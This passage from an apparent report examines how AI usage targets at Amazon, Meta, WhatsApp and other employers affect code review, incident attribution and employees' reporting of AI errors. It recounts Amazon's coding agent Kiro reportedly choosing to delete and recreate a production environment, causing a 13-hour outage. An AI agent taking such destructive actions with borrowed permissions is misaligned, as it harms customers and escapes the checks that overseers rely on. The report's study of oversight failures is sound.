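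An output target can add to the overload even if no one fears punishment. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees mentioned a need "to merge 3 PRs a week" (pull requests) and said that such figures might count for more in performance reviews. A reviewer who raises a problem on Friday may then make a colleague miss that week's target, which gives reviewers a social reason to approve quickly. However, 31% of respondents agreed that authors now take criticism of their code less personally, while 12% disagreed. Some interviewees felt freer to point out small flaws because the author's AI agent would fix them.

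Anxiety can also make people check more. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 staff at a Danish software company that was pressing them to adopt AI. Some checked AI output line by line because they would have to answer for it. But when the researchers showed participants their findings about the strains of adoption, one said colleagues had discussed some of them in corridors and at lunch, "but we never openly confronted them". The remark was about those strains, not faults in the tool, but it suggests that staff can share a worry widely without it appearing in any log.

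Reviewers may also relax simply because they get used to AI-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' changes to open-source software. The overall approval rate rose from 30% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 37% in the later half. Reviewers left 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of reviews than in the first. The researchers think habituation under a growing workload best explains this, but they did not measure code quality directly, so some of the extra trust may have been justified.

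Other open-source data point the opposite way. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of agents' merged changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026. Both results could be true if people are reviewing more changes but reviewing each one less thoroughly. Neither result suggests that reviewers change how carefully they read only when an employer sets a target.

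The remedy depends on whether the cause is overload or fear. A promise that nobody will suffer for criticising AI does not help a reviewer with thirty pull requests waiting, who needs more time, or fewer and better-prepared changes. Adding AI reviewers may not be enough. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up, although most thought it had improved their reviews. The workflow change that respondents most often chose as helpful was expecting authors to check their own pull requests before asking a colleague to review them.

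### How WhatsApp's engineers treated AI changes

Factors other than time also affect how people review AI-written code. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 months of using an in-house AI development system at WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta. Engineers there accepted more than 3,000 of the system's code changes, and about 20% of engineers used it each week. The paper doesn't mention a usage target.

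Some reviewers accepted no responsibility for the AI's changes and approved them as "noop", programmers' shorthand for something that has no effect, even when the summary described an effect. Others assumed they would be fully liable for anything that went wrong, which gave them a reason to avoid complicated changes. The AI's maintainers learn little from either group, because the first doesn't look for faults and the second may not respond at all.

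Clear responsibility for review seems to have helped. When a dedicated group reviewed a clean-up of unsafe code, 83% of the AI changes that no human had edited went into the product. In another clean-up, which relied on code owners across the organisation, the figure was 31%, and the owners ignored many of the proposals. The two jobs differed in other ways, so the reviewers may not account for the whole gap.

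In the clean-up with dedicated reviewers, engineers edited 312 of the 632 AI-generated changes before accepting them, and used what they learned to improve the system's instructions and supporting code. But their haste to finish the job weakened this feedback. They were short of capacity, so they sometimes corrected a change by hand instead of improving the instructions and running the system again, which got the task done sooner but left the AI likely to repeat the error.

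### Why a team might not blame the AI

Mao and colleagues also noticed that people judged AI errors more harshly than human ones, blaming a person's error on the circumstances but treating the AI's as a failure of the whole approach. They say AI-written and human-written code had equivalent bug rates, though they publish no figures for this.

The paper calls this a bias, but it is partly reasonable. One system writes thousands of changes and may repeat a fault in many of them, while an engineer's mistake is more likely to happen only once. The engineers who built the system also wrote the paper, so they have an interest in seeing its critics as biased. Still, a single bug is poor evidence against the whole approach if people produce bugs at the same rate.

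A team that expects this reaction has a reason not to describe a fault as AI-caused. Suppose an AI-written change breaks a payment page. The team could report that the AI misread the existing code, or that it lacked a test that would have caught the problem. Both may be true, so the team can choose either explanation without lying. The first could lead to stricter rules for every AI-written change or the loss of a tool the team likes, while the second leads to a new test. A team with an adoption goal has even more reason to prefer the second. If it gives only that explanation, the people who maintain the AI never hear about the misreading. Mao and colleagues report pressure for stricter checks on AI-written code, but no case of a team withholding the AI label, so it is an inference that teams do this.

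Widespread adoption makes the problem worse. If AI writes 90% of a company's changes, as it did at the company with the doubling target, and its changes fail at the same rate as human ones, a manager who looks only at the labels will see AI behind 90% of the faults. To judge the tool fairly, the manager has to compare the failure rates of AI-written and human-written changes. People who dislike the tool have the opposite incentive, to blame it for faults that had other causes. At Amazon, the labelling of incidents was openly disputed.

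One partial remedy is to record that AI wrote a change when the change is made, before anyone knows whether it will fail. The company that He and colleagues studied did something close to this with a "created-by-ai" label on pull requests, although the researchers could not observe how staff or software applied it. Such a label lets investigators find the AI-written changes behind a set of incidents even if the incident reports don't mention AI. They still have to work out whether the AI's mistake, a missing test or a hurried approval caused each incident.

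## Amazon: a weekly usage goal, disputed outages and a withdrawn leaderboard

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. During that push it had several outages in which AI tools played some part, and it has disputed press accounts of how large that part was. No public evidence shows that the goal caused any of the outages or stopped anyone from reporting a fault. The dispute is an unusually public example of disagreement over what to call the cause of an incident when the employer is committed to the tool involved.

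### The goal and the recommended tool

Amazon launched its coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025, and both uses it in-house and sells it to customers. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership set the 80% goal and tracked adoption closely. Two senior vice-presidents, Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell, signed a memo making Kiro Amazon's "recommended AI-native development tool", according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Amazon had marked OpenAI's rival tool, Codex, "Do Not Use" in October 2025, so engineers who found Kiro unreliable had one fewer alternative.

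The goal was easy to meet. A fifth of developers could ignore AI altogether and the rest needed only one prompt a week, so it gave nobody a reason to run extra queries, as MedTech's monthly quota did. The pressure staff describe came more from their managers. eWeek's *Amazon Workers Warn Rapid AI Push Risks Jobs, Climate, and Democratic Norms* quotes a software engineer who was getting messages about using AI from her direct manager and "all the way up the chain". She had heard that her team was "expected to do twice as much work because of AI tools". Fortune (2025) reported that the head of Ring, Amazon's home-security business, encouraged staff to use AI at least once a day. According to Bizz Buzz, Amazon says that most teams get value from the tools and that it does not mandate their use.

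More than half a dozen current and former Amazon employees told the Guardian that the push to use AI was hurting productivity. The newspaper kept them anonymous because they feared professional repercussions, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*. People are often afraid to criticise their employer in a newspaper, whatever the subject, so these employees may still have been willing to report a bug to the team that could fix it.

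### Thirteen hours in December

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a 13-hour interruption to Cost Explorer in one region in mainland China. Customers use Cost Explorer to track their spending. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI agent Kiro make certain changes, and that its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, citing the same report, adds that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. The engineer also didn't need the second person's approval that such changes normally require.

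Amazon published a rebuttal in February 2026, the day after the newspaper's story. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had used a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Elsewhere, the company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

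Amazon and the newspaper agree on much of what happened but disagree about which part to call the cause. By the newspaper's account, the interruption needed at least three things: an engineer with too much access, no second person to approve the change, and an agent that picked a destructive fix. If any one had been missing, Cost Explorer would probably have kept running. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment, but whether a person would have done so matters a good deal to anyone who maintains Kiro.

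Amazon's main remedy was to require peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This is sensible on either account, because a reviewer can stop a bad command from a person or an agent. The Stack pointed out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

The newspaper's sources also described a second incident, involving another Amazon coding assistant, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee said the two outages were "small but entirely foreseeable" and that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened, but elsewhere within Amazon.

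There is little sign that anyone at Amazon hid the December interruption from colleagues. According to The Decoder, Amazon posted an internal post-mortem, a written account of what went wrong. Amazon says it reviews such incidents even when customers notice nothing, and that no customer contacted it about this one. Internal review therefore covered a failure that customer complaints had not revealed. Outsiders see few of these reviews. The Stack found that only about one AWS incident a year gets a full public post-mortem, and the December interruption became widely known because employees spoke to a newspaper.

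Amazon does sometimes blame its own software in public. According to Engadget, it attributed a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, which disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, to a bug in its automation software. But that outage was far too large to play down, and the software was not a generative AI product that Amazon was urging its engineers to use.

### The March outages and the meeting about them

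Amazon's shopping site had at least two outages within a week in early March 2026. During one on 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times, and the outage reportedly caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. In another, which lasted nearly six hours, customers could not check out or see prices. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 users complained to the outage tracker Downdetector. Amazon attributed that outage to "a software code deployment".

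Treadwell, who oversees the technology behind the shopping site, devoted part of a weekly operations meeting to the problem. The main press account is the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, which drew on a briefing note and an email from Treadwell. Amazon responded in another public statement, saying that the newspaper had since corrected some of its original claims. The two accounts compare as follows.

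| Point in dispute | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | The briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents" | Only one recent incident involved AI tools, and its cause was "unrelated to AI" |
| Code | Some incidents had links to AI coding tools | No incident involved AI-written code |
| Meeting | Treadwell asked staff to attend a normally optional meeting for a "deep dive" | Reviewing incidents is a routine part of the weekly meeting |
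| Approvals | Junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes | Amazon introduced no new approval requirement for engineers working with AI tools |

Some of these statements could be true at the same time. Amazon's denial covers a few outages "over the course of a week", while *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the trend in the briefing note went back to the third quarter of 2025. If AI tools played a part in incidents in October or November, the denial doesn't cover them. "AI-assisted" also doesn't mean the same as "AI-written". An engineer who asks an assistant what to do and then types the change by hand has made an AI-assisted change containing no AI-written code.

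That seems close to what happened in the one incident where Amazon accepts that AI was involved. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon calls this user error and says the cause was unrelated to AI, which is hard to reconcile with its own description. A colleague who had read the same old page might have given the same bad advice, so the tool isn't solely to blame. But if its answer didn't show how old the page was, the engineer missed a clue that might have been visible on the wiki. The people who maintain the tool could perhaps fix that by keeping old pages out of its search or showing their dates, if someone tells them about the problem.

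Amazon did respond to the outages. It updated its internal guidance after the wiki incident, and Treadwell announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shopping site. The Safety Mag reports that for 90 days, engineers working on affected systems had to get extra approvals, document their changes and follow automated reliability checks. Such rules can apply to every change to a critical system, whether a person or an AI wrote it, so they don't contradict Amazon's denial that it singled out engineers who use AI.

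The usage goal might have caused the outages by leading engineers to use agents for jobs they would otherwise have done by hand, or to trust advice they would otherwise have checked, but the public record does not show either. Engadget's report does not date the goal, so the goal may not have applied in December. Job cuts are another possible explanation. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day, though Amazon disputes this. The company had cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October and another 16,000 in January.

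Amazon may have the data to investigate this. People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates* cites an internal document showing that the retail division tracks how engineers adopt AI, how often they use it and whether their measured output rises. If the division also counted serious incidents per thousand changes, it could compare teams that adopted AI quickly with teams that adopted it slowly, before and after the goal was set. If the incident rate rose only in the fast-adopting teams, that would be evidence of harm from AI use. To blame the goal, Amazon would also have to show that those teams would have used less AI without the goal.

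### The deleted words

An early version of the document for the March meeting named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Roytburg attributes this to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, while The HR Digest's *In the Faltering Era of AI, Amazon Conducts a “Deep Dive”* credits CNBC. Amazon's public statement doesn't mention the deletion, and neither account identifies who deleted the reference or explains why.

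The removal may have been innocent. Drafts often contain guesses, and an editor may have cut one that the evidence did not support. If only one of the week's incidents involved AI, as Amazon says, a heading about AI-assisted changes would have misled people at the meeting. The phrase is also vague, since it covers both an agent deleting an environment and an engineer asking a chatbot about syntax. Mao and colleagues noticed at WhatsApp that people tend to read a single AI error as a failure of the whole approach, so a careful manager might drop the label to keep the discussion on things that engineers could fix.

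A worse possibility is that someone removed the words because they embarrassed the company's AI programme. Treadwell had signed the memo recommending Kiro and also led the review of outages in which AI tools were suspected, which would give any manager a reason to prefer another explanation. But his own note acknowledged that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI were not fully established, so he does not seem to have been determined to keep the subject out of writing. Fear of leaks, which would combine both motives, could also explain the deletion.

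The wording matters because companies learn from incidents partly by grouping them. Suppose a company has 40 serious incidents in six months, and AI tools played a part in 12. Reviewers file four of these under each of three causes: access permissions, outdated documentation and missing tests. Three teams each fix their four, which is useful, but nobody looks at all 12 together or asks whether the agents keep acting on information without checking it. Filing all 12 under "AI" would be no better, because managers might restrict the agents but leave the excessive permissions in place, and a careless person could then cause another incident.

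Reviewers can avoid this choice by recording AI involvement separately from cause. The December entry would then read "AI involved: yes" and "contributing causes: excessive permissions, no second approval, destructive action by agent". Amazon could fully accept the first two causes, and someone studying Kiro would still find the incident.

Reviewers can also use such a record to clear a tool of blame, by comparing the failure rates of AI-assisted and other changes. After the December interruption, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That statement is much more credible if the company's incident records consistently note when engineers were using AI tools.

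Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* cites the March outages, whose link to AI is disputed, as a reminder that even the biggest organisations can stumble when they deploy AI. If Amazon's account is right, companies should worry at least as much about outdated documentation and systems that let one mistake spread as about AI.

The deletion is the closest thing in the public record to a lost report about AI, but it does not amount to one. Someone had identified the factor and put it in a document for a senior meeting, so the information had already gone a long way up the company. Amazon says attendees then discussed the wiki incident. The deletion may still have removed the suggestion that several incidents were connected.

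### Kirorank and the needless tasks

In early 2026 Amazon began tracking employees' token consumption on internal leaderboards, including Kirorank, which scored staff on their activity on Kiro. Some employees ran AI agents on unnecessary tasks to use as many tokens as they could, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. According to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which summarises a Financial Times report from May, some did this with MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building agents. One employee told the newspaper, "There is just so much pressure to use these tools."

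Amazon told staff that the token figures would not count in performance reviews. It discouraged managers from using them to measure performance, according to FeedBagel's *Amazon employees inflate AI tool usage stats amid workplace pressure*. Several employees believed that managers were looking at the figures anyway. One of them said that tracking "creates perverse incentives and some people are very competitive about it".

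A token count can act as a target even if no manager uses it, because employees respond to what they think might happen. Suppose that setting an agent a pointless task takes two minutes, or $2 of an employee's time, and that the employee sees a 1% chance that a low count will cost them $1,000 in bonus or pay. The expected loss is $10, so the task is worth running. An official assurance would change that decision only if it brought the perceived chance below 0.2%. Telling managers that the company discourages the use of token counts probably won't do that, particularly a few months after 16,000 people lost their jobs.

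This kind of filler also takes employees little effort. Staff at MedTech had to send each throwaway query themselves and could stop at 200. An agent keeps working after the employee has moved on to something else, and the company pays for the computing. With a ranking, there is no number at which everyone can stop.

NeuronFeed reports that Amazon limited access to team-wide statistics so that only individual employees and their managers could view the data. This would have reduced competition between colleagues, but it did not address the fear that managers were watching, because managers could still see the data.

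Amazon closed Kirorank on 29 May and told Fortune (2026) that the leaderboard had been a beta version that only some employees used. A spokesperson called it an informal tracker created by a group of employees and said it "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake", according to the Miami Herald. Treadwell told staff that its creators had "good intentions" but it had led to extra costs. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*.

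The public explanation was therefore about wasted money. Needless agent tasks can also weaken monitoring, since an employee who only wants to raise their token count has no reason to check the results. Because MeshClaw agents can trigger code deployments and sort email, a pointless task could also, in principle, break something important. No public account connects an Amazon outage to tokenmaxxing, and the December interruption came before the company began tracking tokens on leaderboards.

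There is also no published count of how many employees did this. The evidence is what a few anonymous staff told one newspaper and Amazon's decision to close the leaderboard. The closure at least suggests that the waste was large enough to concern senior managers. Unlike the MedTech logs, this evidence can't be used to estimate what share of recorded use was filler.

Meta had already had a similar leaderboard, called Claudeonomics. An employee built it using data on the token use of more than 85,000 colleagues, and it listed the top 250 with titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, estimated that these would cost $900 million at a developer's published rates, though Meta presumably paid much less. Meta took the leaderboard down within a day or so of a press report about it. Both companies' leaderboards appear to have been the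 work of enthusiastic employees rather than company policy, but they still encouraged waste.

One Meta developer told Gergely that careless AI-generated code seemed to have caused some serious incidents. The developer said the person behind one of them seemed to care more about producing a lot of code than about the quality of the product. This account is closer to the suspected harm than anything the Amazon staff said about tokens, but it is one anonymous engineer's impression of colleagues' motives.

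### The October guidance

On 27 October 2026 Amazon published new guidance for its software engineers, with a memo introduced by Terk Terkowitz, a vice-president and senior engineer in the retail business. Terkowitz wrote that if AI does not help with an engineer's work, that is "a finding, not a failing", and that the engineer should document the reasons, share them with peers and take them to a manager (quoted in Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*).

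This goes further than closing a leaderboard, because an engineer who has stopped using Kiro for some kind of task now has written permission to explain why, and the explanation may reach someone who can improve the tool. Managers also have instructions to examine teams at the 10th percentile of AI adoption to learn why they are not using AI effectively, and to check whether heavy use at the 90th percentile is producing matching gains (Tilo, 2026, *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*).

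Shopify had some success with a similar check on its heaviest users. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asks the biggest spenders what they are building. When someone's spending suddenly jumps, the company cuts off their access until they confirm that the increase was deliberate. Thawar told Gergely that these cut-offs had caught runaway agents and exposed bugs in Shopify's own infrastructure. So a usage count can help uncover failures when someone asks the user what is behind it.

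But Amazon kept the counts. The memo called measures such as token use and tool adoption "deeply flawed" and warned against turning them into targets, but said they were appropriate, if used with care and judgement, for engineers thinking about their careers and their organisation's performance. In May the company had said that token counts would stay out of performance reviews. Tilo notes that the memo doesn't say whether the measures now count in reviews or promotions. An engineer could reasonably read the memo as giving the measures more official standing than they had in the spring.

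Amazon's reason for keeping them is that they have correlated well with the results it cares about. Even if that is true, the correlation may be a poor guide to whether more AI use would improve results. Strong engineers may both deliver more and experiment more with AI, in which case pushing a weaker colleague to use more tokens would raise the colleague's token count but do little for their results. The correlation is also likely to weaken if employees come to believe that their careers depend on their usage numbers, as Goodhart's law predicts.

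Since closing Kirorank, Amazon has used a measure called normalised deployments, which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This is harder to inflate with throwaway tasks, but it doesn't reward an engineer who spends a morning working out why the agent's code was wrong and then doesn't deploy it. Amazon also kept the 80% weekly goal after closing the leaderboard.

The guidance leaves most of the explaining to people who use AI little. They are supposed to document their reasons and bring them to a manager who may already be asking about low adoption, under a memo that describes teams and individuals not adopting AI as "falling behind". A confident senior engineer may be happy to do that, but a new engineer who has found that Kiro mishandles a particular kind of database change could avoid the conversation by using Kiro for something trivial that week and making the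 database changes by hand. That engineer would count towards the 80%, and the people who maintain Kiro would not hear about the fault.

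## What employees say about reporting AI errors

The most relevant survey on whether employees keep AI failures to themselves comes from Writer (2026), which sells AI agents to businesses. With the research firm Workplace Intelligence, it questioned 1,200 employees and 1,200 senior executives between December 2025 and January 2026. According to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*, 28% of the employees had seen AI tools produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten said they felt unsafe raising such problems internally because they feared retaliation. Yet 90% of the executives believed staff were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

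### Who answered, and what their answers can show

HRreview wrongly places all 2,400 respondents in the UK. The method note in Writer's press release lists the US, UK, Ireland, Benelux, France and Germany, while the download page for the full report, Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026), includes Australia but not Ireland or Benelux.

Who counted as an employee matters more. The group included only people who already used generative AI at work, which excludes anyone who tried it, got a bad answer and gave up. Half of the group were managers, according to the breakdown on the download page. Managers may have less to fear from speaking up than the people they manage. If so, the figure for non-managers would be higher than three in ten.

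Writer has a commercial interest in alarming results, because it sells a platform that promises companies more control over their AI. Its summary of the findings, *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), also advertises a 333% return for Writer's customers. In Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study*, a Writer vice-president praises an earlier joint survey for earning "over 100 media hits". The figures may still be accurate, but they are best treated as rough estimates.

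The figures also don't show how many employees had seen a dangerous output and were afraid to report it. About 336 had seen one, and about 360 felt unsafe reporting one. If the two were unrelated, around 100 employees would be in both groups, but the actual number could be anywhere from 0 to about 336.

The gap between executives and staff is less striking than it looks. If 70 of every 100 employees at each company felt safe, every executive could truthfully say staff were generally comfortable. But they would still be overlooking the other 30, who might include the people using the AI for its riskiest work.

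HRreview says the survey report warns that pressure to embrace AI could discourage employees from speaking up, particularly if they fear looking resistant. This is plausible, because 60% of executives in the same survey planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI, and 77% said that people who refused to become proficient would not be considered for promotion. But neither HRreview nor Writer's summaries compare employees who have usage targets with those who don't, and some of the frightened employees may work for companies where criticising anything is risky.

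The survey also asked how people felt about reporting, which is a poor guide to what they do. Someone may feel safe but never report an error, or feel unsafe and still report one that could hurt a customer. It would be more useful to ask people whether they had seen a serious error in the past month, whether they had reported it, and whether they had a usage target. Suppose 60 of 200 employees with a target had seen an error and 18 had reported it, while 40 of 200 without a target had seen one and 16 had reported it. The group with the target would have sent more reports, but it would have reported only 30% of the errors it noticed, compared with 40% in the other group.

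### When a report is also a confession

Employees who report an AI error often have to reveal how they were using AI. In 2025 the University of Melbourne surveyed workers about their AI use with KPMG, which tracks its own US staff against a 75% usage target. UNLEASH's *Psychological safety gaps are quietly breaking workplace AI* (2026) reports that 57% of the employees surveyed said they had concealed their AI use, 66% had relied on AI output without properly checking its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes because of AI.

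Unchecked output is a separate problem from under-reporting, but employees' own mistakes and concealment do affect reporting. An employee who sent a client a wrong figure from an AI can't report the error without admitting they sent it, and one who hid their use of AI has to admit that too.

One argument for usage targets is that they might prompt reports from people who used to hide their AI use, if they kept quiet out of embarrassment. Once an employer expects everyone to use AI, an employee can report that the assistant invented a contract clause without having to explain why they used it.

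It would do much less for people who use forbidden tools. In the Writer survey, 16% of employees said they were using AI tools their employer had banned, and some blamed the poor quality of the company's own AI. These employees know the approved tool is bad enough to justify breaking a rule, but they can't easily explain this without revealing that they broke it. If they had a quota for using the approved tool, they could meet it with filler queries and do their real work in the banned ones.

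Some employees hide their AI use because it works well. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to a Chinese account of the study, Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), one executive found that staff wouldn't say how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. Someone who conceals a useful workflow will probably also conceal its faults. A promise not to punish critics of AI wouldn't help, since these employees fear losing their free time.

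### Why speaking up can seem risky or useless

Research on why employees stay silent about problems at work predates chatbots. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that employees can come to share the beliefs that speaking up about problems is dangerous and that it isn't worth the effort. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Amy Edmondson described unwritten rules that employees follow about speaking up. Employees assume, for example, that they shouldn't criticise something the boss helped to create, and that they need solid evidence or a solution before they raise a problem. They may follow these rules even when their manager would want to hear about the problem.

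A hypothetical claims clerk notices that the company's AI assistant sometimes invents a clause when it summarises a policy. The head of department championed the assistant, so a complaint would sound like criticism of the head. The clerk runs the same request again to get proof, but this time the summary is correct, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. An outside supplier makes the model, and the clerk doesn't know whether anyone there would see a report. These problems could keep the clerk quiet even at a company with no usage target. A target adds the risk that colleagues will think the clerk is complaining because they don't want to use AI.

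Writer's survey categories show how easily people can confuse criticism of AI with resistance to it. Writer says that 29% of employees admitted to "sabotaging" their company's AI strategy, and its examples include refusing to use AI and entering company information into public tools. Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI* reports that an earlier Writer survey also counted failing to report security breaches as sabotage. An employee who openly declines to use an unreliable tool can therefore be counted together with one who conceals a breach. The headline of Angelo (2026), *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*, attributes the sabotage to fear of losing work and leaves out the possibility that some of the tools were bad.

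Junior staff may be the most likely to keep quiet about AI errors. In SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), 45% of entry-level and early-career professionals reported pressure to use AI, and this group felt the most demand to adopt it. They also have little power, and research by Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, cited by UNLEASH, found that feeling powerless makes people more likely to stay silent. The same research found that people speak more freely when their listener seems open, so a receptive manager could offset some of the pressure.

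One survey asked people whether they had stayed silent, but it covered people who build AI rather than office workers who use it. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because raising it felt professionally risky. Fear of losing equity was a reason for 40%, which is a more direct financial motive than most usage targets create. The survey deserves little weight, though, because marketing-style agency studies with startling headlines are easy to produce, and this one counted anyone who had kept quiet in a single meeting.

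### Fixing the output and telling nobody

Employees who aren't afraid can also keep faults from their employer. Anita Tucker and Edmondson observed hospital nurses at work for *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003). When supplies or equipment were missing, the nurses usually found a quick workaround, such as borrowing from another ward. They seldom told anyone who could prevent a recurrence. They had patients waiting, and coping without fuss was part of being good at the job. Tucker and Edmondson called these quick fixes "first-order problem solving" and used "second-order" for efforts that also address the cause.

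Employees can correct AI output even more easily without anyone noticing. UNLEASH describes a hypothetical employee who uses a public AI tool to draft a sensitive message about someone's performance. The tool invents a detail of company policy. She notices, rewrites the message and tells no one. If she had used a company tool that logged usage, the log would have shown one more use, and her manager would have seen only a good message.

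An employee's choice to correct an AI fault without reporting it can be sensible even if she isn't afraid to report it. Suppose she meets the same fault once a week, and correcting it takes three minutes while reporting it takes ten. If a report were certain to get the fault fixed, within four weeks she would save more time than she spent reporting it. If she thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance of a fix, she would expect that to take 34 weeks. Meanwhile, 40 colleagues who each make the same weekly correction lose two hours a week between them.

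When employees correct AI errors without reporting them, the company also doesn't learn which situations cause the errors. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, 2026) discusses a customer-service rule that says to show an upset customer empathy before discussing a solution. The rule fails when the customer just wants to know how much the refund will be, because repeated sympathy makes that customer angrier. An AI system that has only the rule will keep offering sympathy. If an employee rewrites each reply before sending it, the customers are happy, but nobody adds the exception to the system's instructions.

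A usage target could make this kind of repair more common, because an employee with a quota has a reason to keep using the assistant for refund complaints and correct its replies. The surveys don't measure how often this happens.

Sometimes a colleague has to sort out the problems in someone else's AI output. Huxiu describes "Claude grenades", in which a heavy AI user hands colleagues a long AI-generated document, such as seven pages of instructions for the IT team. The document takes seconds to send but can take more than ten minutes to understand. If the IT team sorts out the confusion without telling the sender, the sender never learns that anything was wrong. Some colleagues object. One told a group chat that they weren't going to read AI emails, though this wouldn't help anyone correct a particular fault.

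UNLEASH recommends that employers use a short form to collect reports of near misses, such as an invented citation that someone caught before publication. The form should be about the workflow rather than the employee's character. UNLEASH also suggests treating a sudden absence of reports as a warning sign when AI use is growing. Li and Zhao warn that lasting records that attach names to failures can make people less candid. A company that asks for reports to improve its AI could therefore receive fewer if staff expect the records to appear in their performance reviews.

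### Being seen to use AI

Employers usually track AI use to increase it, but being watched can also make people use AI less, as *Barriers to AI Adoption* found in an experiment. The researcher hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to categorise images. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. Each earned $10, and the best 30%, chosen partly on an HR specialist's ratings, would be offered the same job again at double the pay.

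The HR specialist would see every worker's accuracy and, for a randomly chosen group, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers in that group switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the other workers, and were less accurate (76.4% compared with 79.1%). They also spent about two seconds longer on their initial answers, but those answers were no more accurate.

The workers mainly worried about seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement. Telling some of them that the HR specialist had been told about their good track record made no difference. Their worry had some basis, because when the researcher later asked returning workers to rate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended on picking accurate colleagues.

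Supervisors may be even harsher. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report without judging its quality. They trusted 68% of employees who had not used AI and 24% of those who had. Tangermann says this penalty for using AI appears even in workplaces that encourage it.

None of this research measured error reporting, and its findings could imply either more reporting or less. People who want to show confidence in their own judgement have a good reason to point out the AI's mistakes, since catching one makes them look discerning. At a company looking for AI champions, the same concern for appearances could lead them to keep quiet about those mistakes. An employee with both a usage target and a sceptical supervisor might best serve their own interests by recording plenty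 of AI use, removing any sign of it from the finished work and reporting no AI errors.

A researcher could test this by changing the image task slightly, planting obvious errors in some of the AI's recommendations and giving workers a button to report them. The researcher would tell half of the workers that the evaluator wanted people who use AI a lot, and the other half that the evaluator cared only about accuracy. Because the researcher would know where every error was, comparing the two groups' reports would show whether the demand for AI use had changed how willing workers were to report its mistakes.

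## naviHealth: staff judged on how closely they followed an algorithm

*Denied by AI*, an investigation by the health-news site STAT, reports that managers at naviHealth, a company that reviews rehabilitation care for health insurers, wanted patients' stays to match an algorithm's predictions. That is a stricter demand than wanting staff to use AI, as MedTech and Amazon did. An employee with a usage target can consult the tool, decide that it is wrong and do something else, and the use still counts, whereas an employee judged on agreement with the tool is penalised for the same decision.

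### How naviHealth reviewed rehabilitation stays

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. About half of those eligible choose a Medicare Advantage plan, which a private insurer runs with public money. After leaving hospital, a member may need several weeks in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or therapy. The insurer pays only while this care is medically necessary. In July 2019, UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, gave naviHealth much of the work of deciding when it no longer is. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020 and, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's), renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024.

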